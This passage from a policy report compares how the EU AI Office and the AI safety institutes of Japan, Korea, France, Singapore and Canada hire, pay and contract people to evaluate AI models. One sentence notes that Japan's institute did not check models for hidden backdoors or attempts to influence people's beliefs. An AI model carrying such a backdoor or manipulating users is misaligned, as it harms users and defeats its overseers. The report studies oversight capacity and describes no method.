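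The strongest evidence in favour of using contractors is that the AI Office can buy Americans' work without an exception to the citizenship rule. It would need one to employ the American staff of METR and EquiStamp, which are both American, as contract agents. Contracting also seems politically easier. The Irish Times wrote that the Commission had "quietly hired" its outside specialists, and the contracts are not known to have caused a protest like the one over Scott Morton in 2023.

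Contractors set their own salaries, so they could plausibly also attract people who would refuse the EU's pay. But several of these contractors are non-profits, which may pay much less than AI companies do. The salaries of the people working on the tender are not public, so nobody can currently show that the Commission is getting people it could not have afforded to employ.

Outsourcing is easier to justify for the CBRN lot, which costs about €600,000 a year, as much as six contract agents. Six employees could hardly include a virologist, a chemist, a nuclear specialist, a risk modeller and enough engineers, and the Office would not need most of those specialists every week. The consortium can bring in each of them for the months when they are needed. The case for outsourcing is much weaker for machine-learning engineers, whom the Office needs for almost every evaluation.

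However, the Commission may lose the contractors' knowledge when the contracts end. It will keep the tests, procedures and reporting templates, but the people who know why they chose a threshold, or which questions turned out to be misleading, will work elsewhere. Tests also go out of date as models improve, and somebody has to replace them. There is no evidence yet of how serious the loss will be, because the contracts run until about the end of 2028. Employing people directly would only partly solve the problem, since the Office's contract agents can stay for six years at most.

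Managing a contract also takes staff time. The tender requires the AI Office to take part in the risk workshops, and staff have to read the briefings and check whether each test measures what it should. If each of the six lots occupied one person full-time, that would be about one in six of the safety unit's staff. The Commission has not published how much time its staff spend on this work.

There is some evidence that the Office can check technical work. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the Office was one of three members of the international network that themselves ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents. Pulse-Z's *The benchmark game* reported that a Commission spokesperson claimed "state-of-the-art model evaluation capabilities". The joint exercise supports only the narrower conclusion that the Office could run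 demanding tests in one field by mid-2025. It does not show whether the Office could spot a mistake in a virology test.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem when contractors work with a company's model than when they only write questions. Model weights or business secrets could leak from each additional organisation with access. The Office can reduce this risk by having contractors build the test and its own staff run it on the confidential model. That is harder with red-teaming, where the specialist has to adapt each attack to the model's responses. No leak through an AI Office contractor is known, but the contracts are less than a year old.

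The evidence that suppliers are scarce is much stronger. EquiStamp works on CBRN risks and very probably also on loss of control, and FAR.AI works on two of the six lots. SecureBio had already won a similar contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR works with the UK's AI Security Institute, which provides some of METR's funding. In an earlier notice on Find a Tender, the UK's procurement website, a public body justified awarding a contract without competition by stating that only the research organisation FutureHouse could supply the service.

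Governments that hire the same few organisations compete for their time, much as they would compete for employees. Their tests may also share blind spots. If SecureBio overlooked a way to misuse a model, the tests it builds for the US and the EU could both miss it, and matching results would be falsely reassuring.

Uuk thought there were so few qualified evaluators that he proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into Article 92 evaluations until August 2028, provided they had cut their current ties. He also wanted the Commission to fund independent evaluation organisations, train evaluators and keep a public register of those who have worked with the AI Office. Training would take longer than another tender to produce results, but it would give the Office more people to hire and more organisations to buy from.

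## Japan: a small secretariat inside a public agency

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) had about 30 staff in spring 2026, many of them part-time. That was fewer than the AI Office's safety unit alone had. The Japanese government wants J-AISI to have 200. Unlike the AI Office, J-AISI does not issue fines or approvals, according to *Post Election Japan* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. So far it has mainly written guides for companies that want to use AI safely or test it themselves.

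### One secretariat, 12 ministries and five organisations

J-AISI's staff work in a secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency in Tokyo that answers to the economy ministry, METI, and to the Digital Agency. In its July 2026 slides, J-AISI uses a new English name for IPA, Innovation Platform Agency (J-AISI, 2026). Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute, including the Cabinet Office, the police and the defence ministry. IPA and four research institutes also take part: NICT (communications technology), NII (informatics), AIST (industrial technology) and RIKEN (natural sciences).

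Two committees direct the secretariat. A council of senior officials, led by the Cabinet Office, decides government policy on AI safety. A steering committee, chaired by J-AISI's director, reviews J-AISI's projects. Its members are less senior officials and representatives of the five organisations.

J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It admits that the participants have different rules for handling information and that the many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

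Even J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, works there part-time. She is a former AI researcher at IBM and is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo. In December 2025, one of the two deputy directors also ran another part of IPA, so only one of the top three people worked solely for J-AISI.

The secretariat had seven teams at that time, and most dealt with guidelines, standards, international relations or the use of AI in industry. By July 2026 J-AISI had merged them into three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. The new structure makes evaluation more prominent, but J-AISI has not published how many people work in each team.

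### Full-time, part-time and borrowed staff

The most detailed count comes from J-AISI's *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), a guide for job applicants and for employers that might lend it staff. It reports 35 staff in December 2025, 20 of them full-time. Two weeks earlier, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) had put the number at roughly 30. Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a paper on how to strengthen the institute.

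| Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | roughly 30 | Asia News Network |
| 26 December 2025 | 35, of whom 20 full-time | J-AISI's guide |
| March 2026 | about 30, full-time and part-time | J-AISI's status report |
| 7 April 2026 | 31, including people who also have a post at IPA or RIKEN | Cabinet Office |

The fall from 35 to 31 could mean that people left or that the Cabinet Office did not count some of the part-time staff. Either way, the institute did not grow noticeably that winter.

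J-AISI has not published how many of these people it hired directly and how many came on loan from ministries or companies. Everyone in the secretariat has the status of an IPA employee, which hides the difference. J-AISI, IPA and the Cabinet Office have described the ways of joining, however:

| Route | Working time | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist hired by IPA | Full-time or part-time, for up to five years | Annual salary from IPA |
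| Full-time loan from a company | Full-time, with a day a month back at the company | IPA pays the company at IPA's own rates |
| Part-time loan of a highly specialised person | Two or three days a week | IPA pays the company at IPA's own rates |
| Loan from a ministry | About one to two years | Not published |
| Expert member | As needed | By the hour |
| Working group member | As needed | None |

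Because IPA pays at its own rates, a company that lends a well-paid engineer presumably pays the rest of the salary. To persuade companies to lend staff, J-AISI tells them that their employees will develop by working with excellent colleagues and can bring back the latest information, as long as it is not confidential. Companies may also propose what J-AISI should work on, but J-AISI decides.

These loans bring in skills that IPA might not be able to afford, but they could compromise J-AISI's independence. A company with an employee at J-AISI cannot bid for contracts on that person's projects, but it can bid for all the others. The risk is small while J-AISI mainly writes general guides. It would be larger if a borrowed engineer tested a model made by their own employer or a competitor.

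### Targets of 60, 100 and 200

The government decided to enlarge J-AISI in December 2025, and it produced three different targets within a few months.

The first was to roughly double J-AISI's staff. On 23 December the Cabinet adopted the country's first national AI plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025). It promised the expansion "immediately" and named the UK institute, with about 200 people, as the benchmark.

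Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had set the larger target four days earlier. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, she instructed two ministers to aim for 200 staff, as in the UK, by bringing together people from every ministry, from industry and from universities. She gave no deadline.

The third target comes from the Cabinet Office's paper of April 2026. Its roadmap shows 60 people in fiscal 2026 (ending March 2027) and 100 by fiscal 2028 (ending March 2029). The increase that was meant to happen "immediately" could therefore take up to 15 months, and the only dated plan stops at half of the Prime Minister's figure of 200. The Cabinet Office also notes that the UK institute is aiming for 300, so even with 200 people J-AISI could still be much smaller than its benchmark.

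The Cabinet Office planned to borrow 13 of the additional people from ministries, and started asking for them in mid-February. It wanted officials at the level of section chief or assistant director to start between April and July 2026. The provisional list of posts was as follows:

- 5 for safety guidelines in fields such as healthcare, robotics and finance, and for data quality and certification
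- 3 for management, budgets, contracts and personnel
- 3 for AI security and national security
- 1 for relations with foreign institutes
- 1 for surveys of how people use AI, including misuse

The descriptions of these posts don't mention building or running model evaluations, although the three security officials might do some of that work. If all 13 people arrived and nobody left, J-AISI would have 44 people and need 16 more to reach 60. Most of the new testers would have to be among those 16. The Cabinet Office said in April that J-AISI was already hiring technical staff, mainly researchers.

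As of early December 2026, the latest known public count is 31 staff, from April. J-AISI gave no staff number in its July slides. It is therefore unclear whether the staff has doubled, and the government still has until the end of March to meet its roadmap.

### A budget 23 times as large

J-AISI has received much of its money from supplementary budgets, which the government adds to the regular budget during the year. Japan's Cabinet Office lists ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion from the one for fiscal 2025. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate of ¥200 to the pound, these amounts are £1.9 million and £44 million, compared with the £100 million that the UK institute started with.

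The regular budgets are smaller and harder to attribute. The Cabinet Office's *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）* puts all government spending on AI safety at ¥600 million for fiscal 2025, with J-AISI as the central body. For fiscal 2026, the office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について* requests what appears to be ¥680 million for a new project in which J-AISI and its partners would help secure AI agents and similar systems.

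The ¥8.8 billion is meant for evaluation tools, computing, a test facility and commissioned research as well as for the institute's growth. The government has not published how much of it can go to salaries. But hiring 29 specialists at ¥12 million each, a mid-range salary on IPA's new scale, would take J-AISI from 31 people to 60 and cost about ¥350 million a year, only 4% of the total.

Salaries have to be paid every year, but a supplementary budget may not recur. An institute that offers a five-year contract needs to know it can still pay in the fourth year. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) therefore asked for stable yearly grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI, and wanted the Cabinet Office to become jointly responsible for J-AISI's work. The Cabinet Office replied in April that this needed a change in the law and further study. In July, J-AISI still described IPA as answering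 only to METI and the Digital Agency.

### A special pay scale for specialists

The LDP had also asked the government to let J-AISI pay experts more than civil servants, and more flexibly. Less than three months later, on 3 March 2026, IPA created a new type of post for the institute. IPA's *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構特定任期付職員（AIセーフティ・インスティテュート専門職）に関する規程* (2026) sets seven levels of annual salary for the post. The amounts in pounds use the Cabinet Office's exchange rate.

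| Level | Annual salary | In pounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¥9,000,000 | £45,000 |
| 2 | ¥10,020,000 | £50,100 |
| 3 | ¥12,000,000 | £60,000 |
| 4 | ¥13,200,000 | £66,000 |
| 5 | ¥15,300,000 | £76,500 |
| 6 | ¥17,700,000 | £88,500 |
| 7 | ¥20,550,000 | £102,750 |

J-AISI can match the bottom of the UK institute's salary range of £65,000 to £145,000 from level 4 upwards, and its highest regular salary is close to the middle of that range. This comparison does not adjust for differences in tax and living costs.

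IPA has more freedom than the AI Office in setting salaries. Its president chooses the salary level according to the work, whereas an AI Office specialist's grade depends on years of experience. In special circumstances the president can also set a salary outside the scale, for which IPA sets no upper limit. IPA can change a salary based on performance when it renews a contract.

Other terms are less generous. The contract lasts five years at most, including renewals, and cannot run beyond the fiscal year in which the employee turns 65. Specialists get no retirement allowance, so comparing salaries alone may understate what someone gives up by leaving a permanent job for J-AISI.

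The scale also does not cover everyone who tests models. IPA defines these specialists as people with advanced expertise, a certain level of responsibility and a supervisory role. That fits the head of an evaluation team better than a junior engineer who writes test code. It is not known how strictly IPA applies the definition or how many people it has hired on these terms.

NICT, one of J-AISI's partners, advertised a more ordinary evaluation job. It wanted one person to compare the outputs of AI models, design benchmarks and suggest improvements, which is close to the work of a tester at J-AISI. Applicants needed to know Python or a similar language, machine learning, data tools and cloud computing, and to read technical English. NICT offered ¥459,000 to ¥682,000 a month, or about ¥5.5 million to ¥8.2 million a year, before any bonuses or allowances. The top of that range is below the lowest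 level of IPA's new scale.

Other technical posts pay similar amounts or less. NICT offered six AI security researchers ¥484,000 to ¥516,000 a month and required a record of good publications. AIST offered ¥1,850 to ¥3,000 an hour for a job that required experience writing software that processes human language. The AIST rate would come to between ¥3.6 million and ¥5.9 million a year for someone working NICT's 37.5-hour week.

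There is no known public figure for what Japanese companies pay people who test AI models, so it is unclear how far these salaries fall short of industry pay or whether IPA's new scale closes the gap.

### Who can apply

Foreigners have a better chance at J-AISI than in the Japanese civil service. IPA's rules for the specialist posts contain no nationality condition, though IPA could add one to an individual vacancy. The Cabinet Office accepted only Japanese nationals for a part-time national civil service post advising on AI legislation (*政策参与（非常勤一般職国家公務員）募集要項*, 2026). It wants J-AISI to use Japan's security clearance system, which could make it harder for foreigners to get the most sensitive jobs.

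Language probably excludes more people than nationality does. J-AISI asks all applicants for a score of 730 or higher on TOEIC, a common English test, or at least the ability to read English without struggling. That is a low bar for a researcher who reads English papers every day. It lists no Japanese test, but the guide is in Japanese, and J-AISI's staff draft guidelines for Japanese companies and negotiate with ministries. A foreign engineer without good Japanese could hardly do most of these jobs.

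J-AISI normally requires staff to work in the office, but it allows remote work where someone's circumstances or duties justify it and invites people who live far away to discuss their case. It therefore seems slightly more flexible than the AI Office.

In the guide, J-AISI seeks people with experience in AI development or research and knowledge of how to evaluate models for its technical team, and people with experience with cyberattacks for its security team. None of the seven team profiles mentions biologists or chemists. Yet the Cabinet Office's roadmap includes tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. J-AISI would have to find that expertise among its partners or recruit for skills it did not list in December 2025.

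### What partners and companies do

Much of the technical work published under J-AISI's name comes from other organisations. Japan's Cabinet Office gives two examples. NII created data for making the output of Japanese language models safer, and J-AISI shared that data with other countries. The technology company NEC and others developed a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful content, and J-AISI released the tool.

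METI planned to buy more work of this kind. METI, in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), described a programme that runs until March 2027. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to METI, METI passes it to IPA as a grant, and IPA commissions companies. The programme is to produce at least:

- one guide to developing and using AI agents
- one tool for testing the particular risks of such systems
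- three datasets for training and evaluating models
- one evaluation program
- a proposed scheme for certifying AI systems, based on a study of existing ones

Research institutes and universities have narrower tasks. The Cabinet Office wants AIST to research the safety of robots that work alongside people and help turn the results into international standards. J-AISI and Kyoto University studied how to check whether AI systems comply with laws and standards. A U.S. research firm surveyed how American companies, mainly in finance, combine AI governance with cybersecurity.

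J-AISI also gets unpaid help. More than 30 organisations belong to its working group on safety in practice, which covers robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment. About ten companies have commented on its evaluation software and suggested improvements.

This arrangement gives a secretariat of 30 people far more output than it could produce alone. It also means that J-AISI's staff are only some of the people working on AI evaluation in Japan. NICT, for example, was looking for six researchers, equal to a fifth of the secretariat. But the Cabinet Office thinks J-AISI only uses the partners' results and has not managed to direct their work. Members of its expert groups wanted J-AISI to set priorities that match its resources, and they wanted a regular forum where the partners could speak frankly.

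The LDP wants J-AISI to do more of the work itself. The party's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) proposed that AI developers around the world commission J-AISI to test their most advanced models before release. The party accepted that J-AISI would at first have to rely on other public institutes and companies before building its own testing capacity.

### Explanations for the shortage

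In its status report, J-AISI attributes its difficulty recruiting to a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, and to restrictions on the treatment of civil servants. It does not explain how those restrictions affect people employed by IPA. They probably do so because public research bodies follow civil-service pay, as NICT says it does. J-AISI published the report four weeks after IPA introduced the new pay scale, too early for the scale to have made much difference.

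The Cabinet Office puts more emphasis on money. In April 2026 it wrote that J-AISI, for lack of staff and budget, could not develop evaluation tools or evaluate models by itself, and did not check models for hidden backdoors or attempts to influence people's beliefs. It said the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies. METI also called J-AISI's staffing and budget weak. Both were arguing for a larger institute, but NEC, NII and others do a large share of the work, which supports their description.

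Lack of money was a convincing explanation while J-AISI had ¥380 million. It became less convincing once the ¥8.8 billion was available, because that could cover the salaries of 29 more specialists several times over, at least for a year.

Other obstacles probably add to the shortage, although officials have not named them. The need for good Japanese rules out most of the world's evaluators. J-AISI also competes with its partners NICT and AIST, which advertise for people with similar skills. Loans from ministries bring in staff quickly, but an official who has never tested models and leaves after a year or two will spend much of that time learning. Figures on applications, refused offers and departures would show which obstacle matters most, but J-AISI is not known to have published any.

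## Korea, France and Singapore: institutes inside existing research bodies

Korea, France and Singapore built their institutes from organisations that already employed researchers, whereas Japan created a new secretariat and then had to find people for it. Korea made its AI safety institute a unit of a large state research institute, France grouped four public bodies under one name, and Singapore gave the task to a university centre. Much more is public about Korea's testers than about those in France and Singapore, mainly because members of the Korean parliament asked for the figures.

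### Korea: a quick start with borrowed researchers

Korea's AI Safety Institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded body that develops technologies such as telecommunications and AI. ETRI had about 2,700 employees at the end of 2023, including about 1,900 researchers, according to MWC Barcelona's trade-fair profile, *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*. ETRI's organisation chart lists the AI Safety Institute alongside its laboratories and regional divisions.

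The Korean government announced the plan at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and the institute opened on 27 November, as The Korea Times reported in *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). It could open within six months because ETRI lent the institute its first eight staff. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, the institute planned to have 18 people by January 2025 and eventually about 30.

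The borrowed staff were experienced researchers, but not necessarily experienced in testing AI models. For example, SCAI's *Taewhi Lee* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, describes the lead researcher on the institute's safety framework as a specialist in large-scale data processing and database queries. A data specialist can learn to test models, but this takes some of the time saved by the quick start.

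By September 2026 the institute's evaluation office had seven staff, one of whom dealt with law and standards of conduct. The other six tested whether models help with cyberattacks or give out dangerous biological information, and whether users can get round the models' safeguards. Kim Dong-won (2026) published these figures in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, using data that the science ministry and the institute gave to Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament from the ruling Democratic Party.

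Lee cited the figure of six again at a parliamentary audit on 20 October and contrasted it with 200 people in the UK (Jeong, 2026, *'더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*). That comparison overstates the gap, because the 200 are the UK institute's entire staff, while the six are part of one Korean office. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, so the ratio is nearer 17 to 1 than 33 to 1. Korea may also have technical staff outside the evaluation office, since the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page lists separate sections for AI safety research and for policy and international work.

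There is no known public total for the whole institute in 2026, so it is unclear whether it has reached the planned 30.

Equipment limits the six testers too. They have five servers with specialised AI chips, two of which the institute rents from a commercial cloud company. Lee's office considers this too little to test the largest models thoroughly, so more staff alone would not solve the problem.

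### A place in the law, but not a separate body

The institute opened before Korea had a general AI law. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives it a legal basis in Article 12, which allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. But it remains part of ETRI, and it cannot approve or stop the release of a model. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said in an interview that the institute supplies evidence and that companies and the government then decide (Kim Dong-won (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*).

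Lee wants to amend the Act to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and control over its personnel. He argues that being inside ETRI makes it harder for the institute to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently.

Members of parliament filed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, as Ahn (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The bills Ahn describes cover topics such as AI agents, training data and labels on AI-generated content, and none addresses who hires the institute's staff. One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models. If it passed, somebody would have to assess those models, and the institute's six testers would be obvious candidates for the extra work.

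### What ETRI can pay

ETRI has had more freedom over salaries since June 2024, when the government allowed state research institutes to spend their technology royalties on staff. Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* described this as effectively ending the institutes' pay ceiling for researchers. ETRI benefited most, because it had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years, or about 34 billion won a year (£19 million at 1,800 won to the pound).

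ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, wanted to use this freedom to attract a leading scholar as the institute's director. He named Ha Jung-woo, who ran the AI centre in the cloud business of Naver, an internet company, as one candidate, but the post went to Kim Myung-joo. There is no public evidence that ETRI has used royalties to pay the institute's testers more.

ETRI could probably afford to pay its testers more. An extra 100 million won (about £55,000) a year for each of 20 testers would cost 2 billion won, or 6% of its yearly royalties. But royalties can fall, and ETRI would have to explain to its 1,900 other researchers, some of whom earned those royalties, why colleagues in one small unit were paid so much more.

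The best recent evidence of how Korean specialists respond to government salaries comes from another employer, a unit that the science ministry set up in July 2026 to build AI services for the public. The ministry tried to hire 26 specialists from the private sector as fixed-term civil servants. Eleven passed the selection, but four of them withdrew, leaving seven (Seo, 2026, *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"…야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진*).

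The normal salary ceiling was below 100 million won for 23 of the 26 posts. AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned an average of 106.6 million won in early 2025, and some specialists at large companies earn around 200 million with bonuses. ETRI does not have to follow the civil-service scale, so it may pay more than the ministry did. The institute has not published what it pays its testers.

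The institute also depends on ETRI for staff positions. Applicants must use ETRI's recruitment website, and Lee would not need to demand control over personnel if the institute already had it. It is not publicly known how many positions ETRI reserves for the institute, or whether a government cap on ETRI's headcount limits that number.

Total funding seems less likely to explain the small team. The institute's 2026 budget is 8.9 billion won (£4.9 million). Thirty people at 100 million won each would cost 3 billion, about a third of the budget. But the rest has to cover computing and research, and the UK institute has about 14 times as much money.

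Park (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that the government's draft budget for 2027 contains 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, 36% more than in 2026. This covers the whole science ministry and includes work on deepfakes and ethics. The institute's share is not public. If its entire 2026 budget counted towards that year's total, its share was about 44%, and the same share in 2027 would be about 12 billion won.

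The draft gives 224 times as much to AI performance and infrastructure as to safety and trust, which drew criticism at the parliamentary audit. The ministry said it would announce safety measures in December 2026, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). As of early December, it is not known whether the measures will include more testers.

A wider funding reform could also affect the institute. Korea is abolishing the system under which state research institutes competed for individual projects to cover part of their costs, including salaries. Steadier funding would suit model testing, because a company may release an important model at a time not anticipated in any project plan. But Jeong reports complaints at the October audit that the follow-up measures had not reached the laboratories, and a ministry official conceded there had been too little communication.

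### Who can work at Pangyo

The Korea AI Safety Institute looks for skills similar to those the AI Office wants. On its *AISI Career* page, it asks for people who have run benchmarks on large language models or tried to break their safeguards. It also welcomes experience with safety-critical software, nuclear systems and healthcare, fields in which engineers have long had to show that a system is safe before anyone uses it. The page does not mention biologists or chemists, although the six testers check for biological risks.

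The page lists no nationality condition, but ETRI sets the terms of each vacancy and could add one. Applicants need enough English for technical discussions. The page mentions no Korean-language test, but a tester who doesn't know Korean could do only part of the job. Kim Myung-joo pointed out that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and English, so a foreign test score is not enough to judge how safe it is for Korean users.

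The institute is in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, while ETRI's headquarters are in Daejeon, in the centre of the country. Being in Pangyo makes it easier for the institute to recruit from software companies and work with them, but also easier for its staff to leave for those companies. Researchers whom ETRI sends from Daejeon have to move or commute.

### The consortium and other helpers

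Twenty-four companies, universities and research institutes formed an AI Safety Consortium on the day the institute opened. Each company and university presented what it could contribute, and Kim Myung-joo promised to share solutions so that safety rules would not hold companies back. The institute says on its *Collaboration* page that its role is to help Korean organisations work together on "human resources, technology, and infrastructure".

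That could mean members lend people to the institute, but there are no known public figures on how many have done so or for how long, so the consortium cannot be counted as additional testing staff.

By November 2026, Kim Myung-joo wanted outsiders to do much more of the safety evaluation. He said the institute could not do every evaluation itself, and that specialist companies should cover individual fields while the institute helps them reach an international standard. Testing whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it gets teenagers addicted. The European Commission also divided its testing tender by type of risk, and it found organisations that already specialised in those risks.

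Korea may not have enough such companies yet. Park Ji-hwan, who runs ThinkforBL, said the country has public programmes to train people in AI, chips and security, but none with a curriculum and practical exercises for making AI trustworthy. His company sells that kind of training, so he has a commercial interest in the matter.

On 12 November 2026 the ministry and the institute also started a scheme in which 80 volunteers from the public report errors and risks they come across when using AI. The scheme reduces the searching the institute's staff have to do, but it also adds to their work because they have to verify the reports before using them in research.

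None of these helpers can give the institute access to a model that a company wants to keep closed. Kim Myung-joo called access to unreleased models an unsolved problem, because companies do not volunteer for tests. The institute has asked the government for a test facility that is cut off from outside networks and that it would share with Korean companies.

Companies may have reason to hesitate before handing over an unreleased model. At the October audit, another member of parliament, Lee Hoon-ki, said that 91.3% of the servers at state research institutes had no antivirus software. The ministry replied that many of the machines cannot easily run it. The figure covers all such institutes, and ETRI may be better protected than most.

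### France: four employers under one name

France's INESIA began on 31 January 2025 without hiring a new workforce. According to LNE (2025), it brings together four public bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computing
- LNE, a national testing and measurement laboratory
- PEReN, a government unit that gives technical help to regulators of digital services

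Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* describes INESIA's mission as bringing together the main French organisations that already specialised in assessing and securing AI. Because INESIA is not a legal entity, it cannot sign employment contracts. Its evaluators stay on the payroll of its four members, which each have their own rules on pay and hiring, so an evaluator's salary and chances of promotion depend on which member employs them.

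This design gave France a working test laboratory from the first day. LNE has been measuring AI systems for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations in language processing, image processing and robotics. Many of these must predate today's chatbots. This record is good evidence that LNE can run a careful test, but weaker evidence that it can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

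The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the Prime Minister, leads INESIA, according to Indiplomacy. The economy ministry's directorate for enterprise helps steer it. ANSSI is part of the General Secretariat, which can presumably set its priorities directly. Inria and LNE are not, so INESIA's leaders probably have to agree with them on how much time their evaluators spend on INESIA's work.

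There is no known public count of the people who evaluate models for INESIA. Adding up the four members' staff would give a meaningless total, since most of Inria's researchers do not work on AI safety. A useful figure would be the number of full-time equivalents each member assigns to INESIA's work.

In August 2026, La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* reported that ANSSI was in heavy demand to assess products that contain AI, and was looking for a contractor to give a second opinion on how it planned to carry out future evaluations. The agency may lack some of the necessary expertise, or it may simply have wanted an outside check before committing to a method.

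The other is a new Inria research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, with a budget of €13.5 million, which LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) announced in October. That is about one and a half times the value of the AI Office's whole testing tender. It is unclear how much of the money will pay for people who test models at INESIA's request rather than researchers who choose their own questions.

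### Singapore: a university as employer

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). Researchers at the centre work for the university, not a ministry. Canada also relies on universities, but mostly by giving them grants.

NTU is an autonomous university, so it sets its own salaries and does not have to use the civil-service scale. It can negotiate with a professor who has another offer, which the AI Office cannot do with a contract agent. Younger university researchers usually have less bargaining power, and many have contracts that end when a grant runs out. No public salary range is known for the Singapore institute's testers, so it is unclear whether they earn more than their counterparts in Brussels or London.

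The effect on foreign applicants is probably larger. Unlike the AI Office, a Singapore university can hire a British biologist or an American engineer without waiving a citizenship rule, if the government grants a work pass. The institute works in English, so they would not have to learn another language first, as they would in Japan or for much of the work in Korea. Some national security research may still be closed to foreigners, but the institute is not known to have published rules on this.

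A university can also train its own testers. A doctoral student who spends four years researching attacks on AI safeguards could join the institute with the skills it needs. But universities mainly reward publications, and repeating a known test on a new model rarely leads to one. The most ambitious researchers may therefore prefer to invent new tests, even when the government wants routine ones done quickly.

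Like INESIA, the institute has no known public headcount, and it is unclear how many of its staff work on model evaluations rather than the centre's other research.

### What a host gives and what it costs

| | Korea | France | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the testers | ETRI | ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN | NTU |
| Publicly known number of testers | 6 in the evaluation office | None | None |
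| Who sets their pay | ETRI, within the rules for state research institutes | Each member, under its own rules | The university |
| Can it hire foreigners? | No ban known, but much of the work needs Korean | Depends on the member | Yes, with a work pass |

All three countries saved time by building on existing research bodies. Korea opened an institute with eight people within six months, less time than the AI Office took to complete its first round of recruitment. France started with the most experience, because LNE's evaluators had already worked together for years. But putting four teams under one name does not add testers, so opening INESIA may not have increased France's total capacity.

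The host's other work takes up some of the same people's time. A Korean example from outside the institute is the National Information Society Agency (NIA), where eight employees handle the AI Basic Act's rules on "high-impact" AI, which is used in decisions such as hiring and lending. All eight have other duties, and the agency's plan allots about 30% of their work to this task, as Choi (2026) reported in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*. That is equivalent to about 2.4 full-time staff.

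Korea's safety institute is better protected against competing demands on its specialists because it has its own evaluation office. France is the most exposed. If ANSSI has to respond to a serious cyberattack in the week a new model comes out, the General Secretariat must decide whether the same specialists work on the attack or the model. If LNE has promised an evaluation to a paying customer, INESIA may have to wait.

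A large host can offer testers more job security than a new institute. ETRI could move a tester who wants a change to another of its laboratories, while the AI Office's contract agents eventually have to leave. LNE probably offers the clearest career path, because testing is the laboratory's purpose. At Inria and NTU, testers compete for promotion with researchers who can spend all their time on publications.

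Lee Jeong-heon's proposal would make Korea's institute independent, so it could decide how many testers to hire and what they work on. But it would lose its claim on ETRI's royalties and its easy access to 1,900 researchers, unless the amended law preserved both. It would also have to pay for its own personnel office, accounts and IT from a budget of 8.9 billion won before it could add to its six testers.

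## Canada: public money for research done by universities and the research council

Canada pays other organisations to do much of the research for its AI safety institute, so it needs fewer staff. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), launched in November 2024, has an office in the federal industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). The office coordinates policy and works with foreign institutes. CAISI's two research partners are the National Research Council (NRC), which is the federal government's research organisation, and CIFAR, a charity that gives grants to academics.

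### Where the C$50 million goes

The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives the initial budget as C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026) reports that CIFAR received C$27 million. That leaves C$23 million for the ISED office and the NRC, and no known public figure shows how they divide it.

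Under a contribution agreement, ISED gives CIFAR, a charity, money for an agreed purpose, and CIFAR uses it to fund projects that academics propose. The NRC works under a memorandum of understanding and carries out projects that the government wants, for example on cybersecurity or with foreign institutes.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, reports 13 projects in the NRC stream. They cover deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of AI agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. The NRC stream is the part of the institute's work closest to what the AI Office's testers do, but the number of NRC researchers involved is not publicly known.

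### What CIFAR has funded

CIFAR had announced 24 projects by the end of March 2026, worth about C$4.1 million.

| Announced | Type of grant | Projects | Amount per project |
|---|---|---|---|
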